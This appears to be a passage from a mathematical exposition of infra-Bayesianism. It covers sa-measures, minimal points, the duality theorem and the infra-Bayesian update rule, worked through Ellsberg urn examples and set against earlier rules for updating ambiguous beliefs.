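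The theory also needs pairs in which m is a signed measure. An *sa-measure* (for "signed affine") is a pair (m, b) in which b is at least the size of m's total negative mass. With two outcomes, red and black, we can write a pair as (r, k; b), where r is the mass on red, k is the mass on black and b is the constant. For example, (−1, 0; 1) is an sa-measure whose value on f is 1 − f(red).

No sa-measure can give a gamble a negative value. Where m is positive, f pays at least 0, and where m is negative, f pays at most 1, so m(f) ≥ −N and

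$$m(f)+b\ \ge\ b-N\ \ge\ 0.$$

The condition b ≥ N is also necessary. The gamble that pays 1 where m is negative and 0 elsewhere has the value b − N, which is negative if b < N. So the sa-measures are exactly the pairs that give every permitted gamble a value of at least 0, which makes them a dual cone like those of the desirable gambles.

On n outcomes, 2n pairs generate this cone, two for each outcome x. One has mass 1 on x and constant 0, and its value on a function f is f(x). The other has mass −1 on x and constant 1, and its value is 1 − f(x). The a-measures form a smaller convex cone inside this one.

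### Adding every point that changes nothing

Many sets of pairs give the same h. Taking the closed convex hull was enough to pick out one credal set for each lower expectation, but it is not enough for pairs with constants. Suppose a set contains only (1, 0; 0), which represents certainty that the ball is red. Its value for f is f(red). We can add (0, 0; 1), whose value is 1 for every f, without changing any worst case, since f(red) is never more than 1.

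This example shows why signed measures are useful. Both pairs are a-measures, but to get from the first to the second we have to add (−1, 0; 1), which is not an a-measure because its mass on red is negative. A simple rule that adds everything we can therefore has to use sa-measures.

The *upper completion* of a set B contains every sum of a member of B and an sa-measure. Adding an sa-measure to a pair never lowers its value for any gamble, so B and its upper completion have the same h. If B is closed and convex, another separation argument shows that no other pair can be added to the upper completion without changing h.

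1. Suppose that a pair M lies outside the upper completion, which is closed and convex too. A hyperplane separates them, so some linear function φ is lower at M, by a fixed margin, than anywhere in the upper completion.
2. If φ were negative at some sa-measure, adding large multiples of that sa-measure to a member of B would push φ below its value at M. So φ is at least 0 at every sa-measure.
3. A linear function of pairs gives a weight w(x) to the mass on each outcome x and a weight w₀ to the constant. Applying φ to the 2n generators shows that w(x) ≥ 0 and w₀ − w(x) ≥ 0. Since φ is not zero everywhere, w₀ is positive.
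4. The numbers w(x)/w₀ therefore lie between 0 and 1, which makes them the payoffs of a permitted gamble f. Up to the factor w₀, φ is the value of f. So M values this f below h(f), and adding M would lower the worst case.

A *minimal point* of B is a member that cannot be written as another member plus a non-zero sa-measure. Kosoy and Appel prove that every member of a closed set of sa-measures is a minimal point plus an sa-measure (possibly zero), so the minimal points alone determine h. They also prove that two closed convex sets with different minimal points assign different values to some gamble.

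When a credal set is written as pairs (p, 0), every member is a minimal point, because the difference between two distinct distributions has some negative mass that a constant of 0 cannot make up for. The minimal points therefore include mixtures of other members, which never matter for a worst case, so a computer doesn't need to store them. Aryal and colleagues keep only the extreme points among the minimal points, as one stores a polytope by its vertices.

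What we can add depends on the range of payoffs.

| Payoffs that gambles may have | Pairs that we can add freely |
|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | All sa-measures |
| Any bounded payoffs of at least 0 | All a-measures |
| Any bounded payoffs | Pairs (0, b) with b ≥ 0 |

For example, if a gamble pays 2 on red, the pair (0, 0; 1) is worth less than (1, 0; 0), so adding (0, 0; 1) would matter. Appel recalls that he and Kosoy changed their minds about three times over which cone to add. The definitions here follow their 2020 choice, the first row. They later adopted the last row, which eliminates signed measures and makes several ways of combining beliefs work better.

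### The conditions on an infradistribution

An *infradistribution* is a non-empty set H of sa-measures that meets six conditions.

*Closure*, *convexity* and *upper completeness* (H equals its own upper completion) do not change the value of any gamble. They ensure that each h comes from just one set, so two different infradistributions always assign different values to some gamble.

*Positive minimal points* means that every minimal point is an a-measure. This makes h monotone, because raising a payoff cannot lower its value under a measure without negative mass. A set whose only minimal point is (−1, 0; 1) would value f at 1 − f(red), so a bet on red would be worth less than no bet. H can still contain signed measures, but only as points that upper completion adds.

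*Continuity* requires h to be uniformly continuous, meaning that small enough changes in payoffs cause only small changes in value, and how small is enough does not depend on the gamble. With finitely many outcomes, the other conditions already guarantee this.

Kosoy and Appel often use a stronger condition, which puts a ceiling on the mass of the minimal points. It means that changing every payoff by at most ε changes h by at most a fixed multiple of ε. The two conditions can differ even if there is just one outcome, so that f is a single number. Take the a-measures with mass 1/(2s) and constant s/2, for every s above 0 and up to 1. The smallest value of f/(2s) + s/2 occurs at s = √f, so

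$$h(f)=\sqrt f.$$

This is uniformly continuous, but it becomes arbitrarily steep near 0, where the worst case comes from a-measures with arbitrarily large mass. A ceiling on mass simplifies many proofs, but under the weaker condition, if the values of a sequence of infradistributions converge uniformly, the limit is also an infradistribution.

*Normalisation* requires h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, where the arguments 0 and 1 are the gambles that always pay those amounts. The first equation means that the infimum of the constants over all a-measures in H is 0, and the second means that the infimum of mass plus constant is 1.

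For a single measure, normalising means dividing by the total mass. Here, if a set meets every condition except normalisation, we replace each of its pairs by

$$\frac{1}{h(1)-h(0)}\big(m,\ b-h(0)\big).$$

This shifts and stretches the scale of values, as one might rescale a utility function, and does not change how h ranks gambles. The rescaling is impossible only if h(0) = h(1). Since h is monotone, every gamble then has the same value, and the only minimal point is a pair (0, b). Kosoy and Appel compare this to conditioning on an event of probability 0, but here the rescaling fails because nothing the agent chooses can improve her worst case.

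### The duality theorem

Just as the envelope theorem characterises lower expectations, a duality theorem characterises the functions h that come from infradistributions. They are exactly the functions on gambles with payoffs in [0, 1] that are

- *concave*: h(wf + (1 − w)g) ≥ wh(f) + (1 − w)h(g) for every weight w between 0 and 1;
- *monotone*: raising payoffs never lowers h;
- *uniformly continuous*;
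- *normalised*: h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.

The correspondence is one to one. To recover the infradistribution from h, we take every pair that never values a gamble below h:

$$H=\{(m,b): m(f)+b\ge h(f)\ \text{for every } f\}.$$

The graph of h is a surface above the space of gambles, and each pair defines a flat sheet that lies on or above it. The Legendre–Fenchel transform converts between the surface and the sheets that bound it.

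The half of the proof that starts from H is short. Each pair in H defines a linear function of f plus a constant, and the infimum of such functions is concave. The other properties follow from the matching conditions on H. The other half of the proof starts from h.

1. Since h is never negative, every pair in H is an sa-measure. H is closed and convex, and adding an sa-measure to one of its pairs gives another.
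2. Pick a gamble f₀ and a point slightly above the surface at f₀. The region on or below the surface is closed and convex, because h is continuous and concave, so a hyperplane separates the point from it. That hyperplane is a pair in H whose value for f₀ is only slightly above h(f₀). The worst case over H is therefore exactly h.
3. Suppose that a pair (m, b) in H has negative mass of total size N. Set that mass to 0 and reduce the constant by N. To see that the new pair is still in H, take any f and raise its payoff to 1 wherever m is negative. The old pair gives the raised gamble the same value as the new pair gives f. This value is at least h of the raised gamble, and so at least h(f), because h is monotone. The old pair is then the new pair plus a non-zero sa-measure, so it was not minimal. All minimal points are therefore a-measures.

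Continuity is necessary even with one outcome. Let h(0) = 0 and h(f) = 1/2 + f/2 for every f above 0. This function is concave, monotone and normalised, but any line that lies above it has a height of at least 1/2 at f = 0, so no set of pairs can produce h(0) = 0.

The theorem also covers infinite outcome spaces that are compact metric spaces, such as the space of all infinite sequences of bits, if the gambles are continuous. The continuous linear functions of such gambles correspond to countably additive signed measures, so the finitely additive distributions that complicate infinite credal sets do not arise. However, a bet on an event may not be a permitted gamble, because its payoff can be discontinuous at the event's boundary. Bets on the first n bits of a sequence are still continuous, and those are the bets that matter to an agent who updates on a finite history.

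### What infradistributions give up

A lower expectation has all the properties in the theorem and more. (Scaling and shifting must of course keep the payoffs between 0 and 1.)

| Property | Credal sets | Infradistributions |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | Yes | Yes |
| Concave | Yes | Yes |
| h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Positively homogeneous: h(λf) = λh(f) | Yes | Not always |
| Additive in constants: h(f + c) = h(f) + c | Yes | Not always |

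The envelope theorem's superadditivity property can also fail, since it depends on homogeneity. In the one-outcome example h(f) = √f, two payoffs of 1/4 are worth 1/2 each, but their sum, a payoff of 1/2, is worth only about 0.71. If h has both of the last two properties in the table, it is superadditive and is the lower expectation of a credal set. Kosoy and Appel call such an infradistribution *crisp*. If h is also linear, the credal set contains a single distribution.

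Concavity and normalisation still limit h. They imply that a sure payment of c has a value of at least c, and that scaling a gamble down by a factor λ leaves at least λ of its value.

### An example on red and black

Take the two a-measures (1/2, 0; 1/2) and (1/2, 1; 0). One has a mass of 1/2 on red and a constant of 1/2, and the other has a mass of 1/2 on red, a mass of 1 on black and no constant. The value of a gamble is

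$$h(f)=\min\big(\tfrac12f(\text{red})+\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12f(\text{red})+f(\text{black})\big)=\tfrac12f(\text{red})+\min\big(\tfrac12,f(\text{black})\big).$$

| Gamble | Under (1/2, 0; 1/2) | Under (1/2, 1; 0) | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on red | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 on black | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 on black | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sure 1/4 | 5/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Sure 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Sure 1 | 1 | 3/2 | 1 |

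The function h is monotone, concave and continuous, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, so it belongs to an infradistribution. The minimal points are the two a-measures and all their mixtures. No point among these equals another plus a non-zero sa-measure, because moving along the segment either lowers the constant or removes twice as much mass from black as it adds to the constant.

We can also describe the whole set H with inequalities. Since h is linear where black pays at most 1/2 and also where it pays at least 1/2, a pair (r, k; b) is in H if its value is at least h at the corners of these two regions. This gives

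$$\begin{aligned}&b\ge0, && r+b\ge\tfrac12, && \tfrac k2+b\ge\tfrac12,\\ &r+\tfrac k2+b\ge1, && k+b\ge\tfrac12, && r+k+b\ge1.\end{aligned}$$

The signed pair (−1/2, 0; 3/2) passes all six tests. No ordinary distribution with a constant of 0 passes them all, because it would have to put probability at least 1/2 on red and at least 1 on black.

Under h, a sure payment of 1/4 has the value 3/8. Its expected value is 1/4 under every distribution, so no credal set gives h. h also ranks gambles differently from any lower expectation, so it is not just a lower expectation on an unusual scale. For example, a ticket that pays 1/2 on black and a sure payment of 1/3 both have the value 1/2. If we double all the payoffs, the ticket is still worth 1/2 but the sure payment is worth 5/6. An agent who follows maximin with a credal set would stay indifferent between them.

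### What a value of 3/8 can mean

Nobody should pay 3/8 for a sure 1/4. The number makes sense once we undo the normalisation. Multiplying both a-measures by 2/3 preserves the ranking and gives (1/3, 2/3; 0) and (1/3, 0; 1/3). The first is now an ordinary distribution. The second gives red a probability of 1/3 and can be read as leaving the other 2/3 to something that f does not affect and that is worth 1/2 to the agent. (As the next section shows, these are the urn's numbers after the bettor learns that the ball is not yellow, for one choice of what yellow would have paid.)

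On this scale, a gamble that always pays 0 has a worst case of 0, one that always pays 1/4 has a worst case of 1/4, and one that always pays 1 has a worst case of 2/3. Since 1/4 is three-eighths of 2/3, the number 3/8 is the fraction of the value still at stake that a sure payment of 1/4 secures, not a price.

The same reading explains a mass greater than 1. The mass of 3/2 here results from stretching a range of length 2/3 to length 1. We can interpret a mass below 1 as some chance that the agent never faces the gamble, but that interpretation doesn't work for a mass of 3/2.

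A larger payoff on black raises the worst-case value only until the payoff reaches 1/2. Below 1/2, the worst case is the a-measure with mass on black. Above 1/2, the worst case is the other a-measure, which puts no mass on black, so further increases have no effect.

It is less obvious what such an object claims about the world. A credal set can be read as the claim that the true distribution is one of its members. Kosoy suggests reading a general infradistribution as a guarantee whose strength depends on the true distribution. If p is the true distribution and (λp, b) is in H, with λ > 0, then λp(f) + b ≥ h(f), so

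$$p(f)\ \ge\ \frac{h(f)-b}{\lambda}.$$

For a credal set, this guarantees an expected payoff of at least h(f) under every member. In the example, if red has probability 1/3 and black 2/3, the agent can expect at least 2/3 of h(f). For the sure payoff of 1/4, this bound is 1/4. If the ball is certain to be red, the bound is 2h(f) − 1, which guarantees nothing when h(f) is 1/2 or less. Kosoy describes non-crisp infradistributions as fuzzy properties of the true distribution, which is where the word "crisp" comes from.

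This interpretation does not settle where the masses and constants should come from. A reader of the original posts objected that one seems to choose a set to rationalise the agent's behaviour, when the facts of the situation ought to determine the set. The objection is stronger against an agent who starts with such a set than against one who reaches it by updating a credal set, because in the second case the credal set and the payoffs determine the masses and constants. Either way, the constant is in units of utility, so an infradistribution describes what the agent cares about as well as what she believes.

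### Variational preferences and other special cases

Variational preferences already attach a constant to each distribution p, its penalty c(p), so each distribution with a finite penalty acts as the a-measure (p, c(p)). The smallest penalty is 0, which gives h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. For the earlier coin with penalty (p − 1/2)², the pairs are

$$\big(p,\ 1-p;\ (p-\tfrac12)^2\big),\qquad 0\le p\le1.$$

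All of these points are minimal and extreme, so a finite list like that of Aryal and colleagues could only approximate this infradistribution. Kosoy's guarantee here is that the expected payoff is at least h(f) minus the penalty of the true distribution, so the guarantee is 0.04 lower for a coin with a 0.3 chance of heads.

No penalty function reproduces the ranking in the red-and-black example, because variational preferences are additive in constants. If two options have equal value, adding the same amount to every payoff of both leaves them tied. In the example, the ticket that pays 1/2 on black and the sure payment of 1/3 had equal values, but after 1/2 is added to every payoff, the ticket is worth 3/4 and the sure payment is worth 11/12.

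Kosoy and Appel identify several families of infradistributions by their minimal points.

| Minimal points | Property of h | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Mass 1 and constant 0 | Homogeneous and additive in constants | Crisp |
| Mass 1 | Additive in constants | C-additive |
| Constant 0 | Homogeneous | Homogeneous |
| Mass and constant add up to 1 | Shortfalls from 1 scale: 1 − h(1 − λf) = λ(1 − h(1 − f)) | Cohomogeneous |

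On payoffs between 0 and 1, the C-additive family consists of the variational preferences. A cohomogeneous infradistribution can be read as a set of distributions, each with some chance that the agent skips the gamble and receives the best possible payoff. An infradistribution with any two of the last three properties is crisp. The red-and-black example has none of the three, because one of its a-measures has mass 1/2 and constant 1/2, and the other has mass 3/2 and constant 0.

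### Old mathematics and new

Kosoy and Appel call their results on upper completion and minimal points fairly elementary and think it likely that someone in convex analysis has proved them in greater generality. They also acknowledge earlier research on sets of distributions as imprecise probability, and a book on non-linear expectations by the mathematician Shige Peng. They arrived at similar ideas independently before learning of this work.

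They regard two things as new. The first is the extra data, which make a dynamically consistent update rule possible, and the second is the treatment of environments that respond to an agent's actions. The extra data are only partly new, because variational preferences already had a constant for each distribution in 2006. The new part is letting the mass vary as well and using the pair to carry information through an update.

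It is also unclear how much of the generality the theory needs. The authors now direct newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which works mostly with credal sets. It introduces more general objects only in its fifth part, where it formalises problems such as Newcomb's, in which the environment contains a predictor of the agent's choice. Kosoy has said that cohomogeneous infradistributions seem to suit some applications better than crisp ones. The progress on learning algorithms, however, suggests a class even narrower than the crisp ones.

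## How an infradistribution is updated

After the bettor learns that the ball is not yellow, what her ticket would have paid on yellow still matters, because it affects which urn is worst for the plan she made. The infra-Bayesian update stores that payoff, weighted by the probability of yellow, in the constant b of each pair (m, b).

### Restricting and rescaling

Let E be the event that the agent learns has occurred. The *off-event function* g gives a payoff between 0 and 1 to each outcome outside E. The mathematics works with any such function, but the natural choice is the payoff the agent would have received if E had not occurred.

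Write m_E for the measure m with its mass outside E set to 0, and m_{E′}(g) for the sum of m(x)g(x) over the outcomes outside E. The raw update changes each pair as follows:

$$(m,b)\ \mapsto\ \big(m_E,\ b+m_{E'}(g)\big).$$

This step removes the mass outside E and adds the payoff it would have earned to the constant. The new pair therefore gives a gamble f on E the same value that the old pair gave to the combined gamble that pays f on E and g outside it. So the worst-case value of f over the new pairs equals h(f, g), the worst-case value of the combined gamble under the original infradistribution.

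These values no longer run from 0 to 1. A gamble that pays 0 throughout E is now worth h(0, g), and one that pays 1 throughout E is worth h(1, g). Let P_g(E) stand for the difference,

$$P_g(E)=h(1,g)-h(0,g).$$

To normalise, we subtract h(0, g) from every constant and divide everything by P_g(E). The whole update is then

$$(m,b)\ \mapsto\ \frac{1}{P_g(E)}\big(m_E,\ b+m_{E'}(g)-h(0,g)\big),\qquad h_g(f)=\frac{h(f,g)-h(0,g)}{h(1,g)-h(0,g)}.$$

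The first formula updates the members of the set, after which we may have to take the closure and upper completion. The second formula gives the same update for the functional.

For a single distribution p, the value h(f, g) is the sum of f's contribution on E and g's contribution outside it. The second part is the same whether the agent gets f, 0 or 1 on E, so it cancels, and

$$h_g(f)=\frac{p(1_Ef)}{p(E)}=p(f\mid E).$$

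This is Bayes' rule, and g has no effect on it. With several distributions, g's contribution differs between them, so it doesn't cancel and can change which distribution gives the worst case.

Aryal and colleagues point out that the raw update is linear. It maps line segments to line segments and cannot create new vertices, so a program only has to update the extreme points it has stored. Some of the updated points may no longer be minimal, as happens in two of the urn computations below.

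The same idea covers unreliable observations. Suppose that outcome x produces the observation with probability L(x). Instead of cutting m off outside E, we multiply it by L, and the remaining mass earns g:

$$(m,b)\ \mapsto\ \big(Lm,\ b+m((1-L)g)\big).$$

For example, a friend might look at the ball and report "not yellow" for every ball that isn't yellow and for a quarter of the yellow balls. The all-yellow distribution has a mass of 2/3 on yellow. After the report "not yellow", a mass of 1/6 stays on yellow and the other 1/2 becomes the constant g/2, where g is what the bet would have paid on a yellow ball if the friend had recognised it as yellow. A continuous L also avoids the trouble with discontinuous bets in infinite outcome spaces.

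Updating on two observations one after the other with the same g gives the same result as updating once on both, so the order of the observations does not matter.

### Three payoffs on yellow

The worst case over the urn's credal set is

$$h(f)=\tfrac13f(\text{red})+\tfrac23\min\big(f(\text{black}),f(\text{yellow})\big),$$

since the 60 unknown balls may all be of whichever colour pays less. Yellow is the only outcome outside E when the bettor hears "not yellow", so g is a single number. Putting it in place of f(yellow) and normalising gives

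$$P_g(E)=\frac{1+2g}{3},\qquad h_g(f)=\frac{f(\text{red})+2\min(f(\text{black}),g)}{1+2g}.$$

As before, (r, k; b) stands for a pair with mass r on red, mass k on black and constant b. The raw update leaves the all-black distribution unchanged at (1/3, 2/3; 0) and turns the all-yellow distribution into (1/3, 0; 2g/3).

| Payoff on yellow | Extreme minimal points after the update | Bet on red | Bet on black |
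|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0 | (1, 0; 0) | 1 | 0 |
| g = 1/2 | (1/2, 1; 0) and (1/2, 0; 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| g = 1 | (1/3, 2/3; 0) | 1/3 | 2/3 |

With g = 0, rescaling gives (1, 2; 0) and (1, 0; 0). The first has the same mass on red as the second and more on black, so it never gives a lower value. Only (1, 0; 0) is therefore minimal, and it represents certainty that the ball is red.

With g = 1, the all-yellow distribution becomes (1/3, 0; 2/3). This is the all-black distribution, (1/3, 2/3; 0), plus (0, −2/3; 2/3), which is an sa-measure because its constant is as large as its negative mass. So only the all-black distribution affects the result, which is an ordinary distribution with probability 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black.

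With g = 1/2, both pairs remain minimal. They are the two a-measures from the previous section's red-and-black example, and no credal set can reproduce their ranking of gambles. The payoff on black counts only up to 1/2 because, when black pays more than the 1/2 that yellow would have paid, the worst urn is the one with no black balls.

### How the update keeps plans consistent

The formula for h_g subtracts the same number from every h(f, g) and divides by the same positive number, so

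$$h_g(f_1)\ge h_g(f_2)\quad\text{exactly when}\quad h(f_1,g)\ge h(f_2,g).$$

After learning E, the agent ranks her remaining options exactly as she previously ranked the plans that match those options on E and pay g outside it. Red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow both pay 1 on yellow, so g = 1, and she still prefers black-or-yellow, by 2/3 to 1/3. The bets on red and black alone pay nothing on yellow, so g = 0, and she still prefers red. She therefore keeps both of Ellsberg's preferences after learning that the ball is not yellow, whereas elementwise conditioning reversed one of them.

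Adding Hanany and Klibanoff's third option, which here pays 0.6 on red or black, does not change the choice either. It is worth 0.6 in both cases, less than the bet on red when g = 0 and less than the bet on black when g = 1. Unlike their rules, the infra-Bayesian update depends only on g, not on which options were available, and it preserves the whole ranking of plans that share g. The tradeoff is that the result may no longer be a credal set.

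The consistency applies only to plans with the same payoffs outside E. Hanany and Klibanoff restrict their own requirement in the same way and explain why. Someone who has divided a fixed budget between bets on several colours will wish she had bet everything on black if she sees black. This wish is consistent with her original choice, because betting everything on black would have paid less if one of the other colours had come up.

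The update is also relevant to dilation. In the earlier example, the agent hears whether a fair coin and an independent event Y of unknown probability p "match" (the coin lands heads and Y occurs, or it lands tails and Y does not). She then chooses between a bet that pays 1 on heads and a guaranteed payoff of 0.4. Under elementwise conditioning, she took the 0.4 whether or not they matched.

Now suppose she plans to bet on heads whatever she hears. After a match, the pair for each p has mass p/2 on heads and (1 − p)/2 on tails. Its constant is (1 − p)/2, the chance that the coin would have landed heads without matching. Before rescaling, the two options are worth

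$$\text{bet: }\ \frac p2+\frac{1-p}2=\frac12,\qquad \text{sure payment: }\ 0.2+\frac{1-p}2\ \ge\ 0.2.$$

The worst cases are 1/2 and 0.2, so she keeps to the bet and has no reason to avoid the information.

Suppose instead she expects to take the 0.4 after a mismatch. The constant is then 0.2 for every p. The bet has a worst case of 0.2, at p = 0, while the sure payment is worth 0.4, so she takes the payment after a match too. Taking the payment either way is also a stable plan, although it is worth only 0.4 and betting either way is worth 0.5. The update makes an agent carry out a good plan once she has it, but to find that plan she has to compare whole plans at the start.

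### Is the result still a belief?

Two bettors with the same credal set learn that the ball is not yellow. The bettor who would have won nothing on yellow becomes "certain" of red, while the one who would have won 1 gives red a probability of 1/3. They have the same evidence about the ball, so their different probabilities cannot reflect a difference in how likely red is.

The certainty also affects which bets she chooses. With g = 0, a ticket on red is worth 1, so the first bettor prefers it to a sure 0.99, even though she knows that the urn may hold 60 black balls, in which case the ticket wins only one time in three. The choice made sense before the update, when the ticket had a lower expectation of 1/3 and a payment of 0.99 that is called off if the ball is yellow had a lower expectation of 0.33. But she now knows that the ball is not yellow, so she would receive the 0.99 for certain.

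"Certain of red" here means that only the payoff on red can raise her worst case. Kosoy and Appel read P_g(E) in a similar way, as the amount of value at stake within E given what happens outside it. When g is 0 everywhere and h comes from a credal set, P_g(E) is the lower probability of E. When g is 1 everywhere, it is the upper probability. For "not yellow" these are 1/3 and 1. Any other g gives something in between. (If p is the member that gives the worst case for the gamble paying 1 on E and g outside, the gap between h(1, g) and h(0, g) is at least p(E). The member that gives the worst case for 0 on E shows in the same way that the gap is at most its own probability for E.)

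The updated object can arguably still be called a belief. Hanany and Klibanoff regard dynamic consistency, the requirement that an agent carry out her plans, as the primary justification for Bayes' rule. Under expected utility, this requirement forces her to update by that rule. The infra-Bayesian update keeps the requirement while using many distributions instead of one. Hanany and Klibanoff also credit the economist Mark Machina with emphasising that, when preferences are not separable across events, a consistent agent's later preferences must depend on more than the event she has observed.

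For a single distribution, though, the rule that preserves plans also gives the probability of each outcome given the evidence. With a credal set, the two tasks need different rules. If somebody asks the bettor how likely red is, elementwise conditioning gives the range from 1/3 to 1, whatever tickets she holds. It seems better to treat the original credal set and the observation together as her belief. The updated infradistribution then combines that belief with her plan and gives what they imply for her remaining choices. With the update, she doesn't have to remember every payoff outside E, as she would if she ranked whole plans by the original set, because one constant for each measure is enough.

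If a credal set is rectangular and every member gives E a positive probability, g can change the values of gambles on E but not their ranking, so it doesn't affect choices between them. As in the urn example, however, using a rectangular set can mean leaving out some of what the bettor knows.

The dependence on g would be worse if the agent could choose g. Aryal and colleagues set g equal to the return function, which assigns a total payoff to every complete history of actions and observations. The agent's goals therefore determine g, and she cannot adjust it to get a convenient posterior. She still has to know what she would have done in histories that did not happen, since that affects how probable each one was.

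Even with g fixed in this way, large stakes outside the observed event can make the update behave oddly. In a concrete example, *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* reports that an agent's updates become extremely sensitive to outliers when she cares a lot about things that her past observations make unlikely.

### Gilboa and Schmeidler's rules

Updating with a fixed payoff outside the event is older than infra-Bayesianism. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, working paper 1991, journal version 1993) gives axioms for several such rules. As *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires 2002) describes them, the agent fixes one act outside E. After learning E, she prefers one option to another exactly when she preferred it in advance with both options replaced by the fixed act outside E. The infra-Bayesian update ranks options in the same way, with g as the fixed act.

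Gilboa and Schmeidler favour filling in the best prize, which corresponds to g = 1. They call this rule pessimistic because the agent reasons as if the best possible thing would have happened had E not occurred, so E disappoints her. The opposite rule fills in the worst prize, g = 0, so E looks like good news to her.

The two rules treat the mass of a belief function differently. The urn's belief function puts a mass of 2/3 on {black, yellow}, which goes to whichever colour pays less. If yellow would have paid 1, it never pays less than black, so the mass goes to black. This is *Dempster–Shafer conditioning*, which moves each set's mass to the part of the set that is still possible. If yellow would have paid 0, it never pays more than black, so the mass of {black, yellow} adds nothing to the bet's value, whatever black pays. Under this rule, only sets inside E keep their mass, which leaves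 {red}.

Wang (2003), in *Conditional preferences and updating*, cites a result of Gilboa and Schmeidler about agents who rank gambles by Choquet integrals. To still rank gambles by a Choquet integral after updating, such an agent must assume that the event that did not happen yields either the highest or the lowest possible payoff. In the urn example, the intermediate payoff g = 1/2 makes a ticket that pays 1/2 on black worth as much as one that pays 1, whereas doubling every payoff doubles a Choquet integral. Expectations under an infradistribution need not scale this way, so an infradistribution can be updated with any g.

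Gilboa and Schmeidler define maximum-likelihood updating for agents with a set of distributions. They show that it coincides with the best-prize rule for agents whom both theories can describe, which are those with a credal set and a Choquet integral that give every gamble the same value. In the urn example, both rules leave only the all-black distribution.

For other credal sets, the update with g = 1 can differ from maximum likelihood. An example is the segment between the distributions (3/4, 1/4, 0) and (0, 1/2, 1/2), with the colours in the usual order. Only the first makes "not yellow" certain, so maximum likelihood keeps only that distribution and values a bet on red at 3/4. The infra-Bayesian update with g = 1 gives the pairs (3/4, 1/4; 0) and (0, 1/2; 1/2), both of which are minimal. The bet is worth 3/4 under the first pair and 1/2 under the second, so its value is 1/2. The rules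 agree again if we enlarge the segment to the set of all distributions that satisfy its bounds on events. Maximum likelihood then keeps every distribution that rules out yellow, and the lowest probability these give red is 1/2.

*Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) points out this kind of mismatch and characterises how good the consequence outside E has to be for the maximum-likelihood distribution to determine the value. For the bet on red in this example, yellow would have to pay at least 3/2, which is above the maximum of the payoff scale.

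Elementwise conditioning also has a place in this picture. Pires derives it from an axiom that links preferences before and after E. If the agent would be indifferent between f and a constant payoff μ after learning E, she must be indifferent in advance between μ and the gamble that pays f on E and μ outside it. In the notation used here, the updated value of f solves

$$h(f,\mu)=\mu.$$

Elementwise conditioning also fills in a payoff outside E, but it uses each gamble's own updated value, μ, as that payoff. For the bet on red in the urn, the equation is 1/3 = μ. For the bet on black, it is (2/3)μ = μ, so μ = 0. The rule therefore compares the two bets with different payoffs on yellow, so it can reverse a preference between plans that paid the same on yellow.

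Pires defends the rule as cautious. It keeps even distributions that gave the observation E a very small probability. She grants that this may seem extreme, but argues that a conservative agent should not reject a distribution until sure that it is wrong. Maximum likelihood updating keeps only the distributions that gave E the highest probability. The infra-Bayesian update initially rejects none. A distribution that gave E a small probability keeps a small mass, and its constant determines whether it can still produce a worst case.

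An agent who always fills in the same payoff g for the outcomes that the news rules out will keep to some plans and abandon others. In both of Ellsberg's problems, the bettor chooses black if g = 1 and red if g = 0. Gilboa and Schmeidler's g represents a fixed attitude to news, but the infra-Bayesian g has to change with the plan, because the agent is sure to keep to it only if g matches the payoffs the plan would have given for those outcomes.

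### Updating a prior over infradistributions

An agent may assign ordinary probabilities to several infradistributions, each serving as a hypothesis. If hypothesis i has functional hᵢ and prior weight wᵢ, the mixture's value for f is the weighted average Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ(f). In terms of sets, an adversary picks one pair from each hypothesis but cannot change the weights.

Kosoy and Appel prove that updating the mixture gives

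$$h_g(f)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,P_{g,i}(E)\,h_{g,i}(f)}{\sum_i w_i\,P_{g,i}(E)},$$

where h_{g,i} is the updated version of hypothesis i and P_{g,i}(E) is the value it puts at stake in E. The agent can update each hypothesis separately and then reweight them, as in Bayes' theorem, with P_{g,i}(E) in place of the probability of the evidence. The proof takes two lines. For the mixture, h(f, g) − h(0, g) is the weighted average of the same differences for the hypotheses, and each difference equals P_{g,i}(E)·h_{g,i}(f) by the definition of the update. Dividing by the value at f = 1 gives the formula.

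If every hypothesis is a single distribution, the formula is Bayes' theorem. Otherwise the new weights depend on g. Suppose the bettor thinks it equally likely that the urn is Ellsberg's, with an unknown number of black balls, or that it holds 30 balls of each colour. She then hears "not yellow". P_g(E) is 2/3 for every g under the second hypothesis and (1 + 2g)/3 under the first.

| Payoff on yellow | P_g for Ellsberg's urn | P_g for 30 of each | New weight of Ellsberg's urn |
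|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| g = 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| g = 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 3/5 |

The same report can lower, leave unchanged, or raise the weight of the Ellsberg urn hypothesis, depending on what a yellow ball would have paid. The new weights are therefore hard to interpret as probabilities that each hypothesis is true. They measure how much each hypothesis should influence the remaining choices.

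The update fails if P_g(E) is 0, because in that case nothing the agent could receive within E would improve her worst case. For a single distribution, this happens only when E has probability 0, but for a credal set it can happen even when some members assign E a fairly high probability.

Suppose that the bettor with Ellsberg's urn holds a ticket on red and learns that the ball *is* yellow. The payoffs outside this event are 1 on red and 0 on black, and a payoff of f on yellow gives a worst case of

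$$\tfrac13+\tfrac23\min(0,f)=\tfrac13,$$

whatever f is. If someone now offers her a free prize of 1, she is indifferent, even though she knows that the ball is yellow and the prize is hers for the asking. Her plan's worst case is an urn with no yellow balls, where the prize would never have been on offer. Yet yellow had an upper probability of 2/3. Had her ticket paid 1 on black as well, the worst case would have been 1/3 + 2f/3, and she would have taken the prize.

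A broader prior removes this indifference. Suppose the bettor gives a weight of only 0.01 to the hypothesis that there are 30 balls of each colour. After she learns "yellow", Ellsberg's urn has P_g(E) = 0 and loses all its weight to the other hypothesis, which has P_g(E) = 1/3, so she accepts the prize. More generally, any hypothesis under which her remaining choices cannot affect the worst case loses all its weight, however probable she thought it was. The update of the whole mixture fails only if every hypothesis with positive weight is like this.

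## Ordering sets of measures and combining them as propositions

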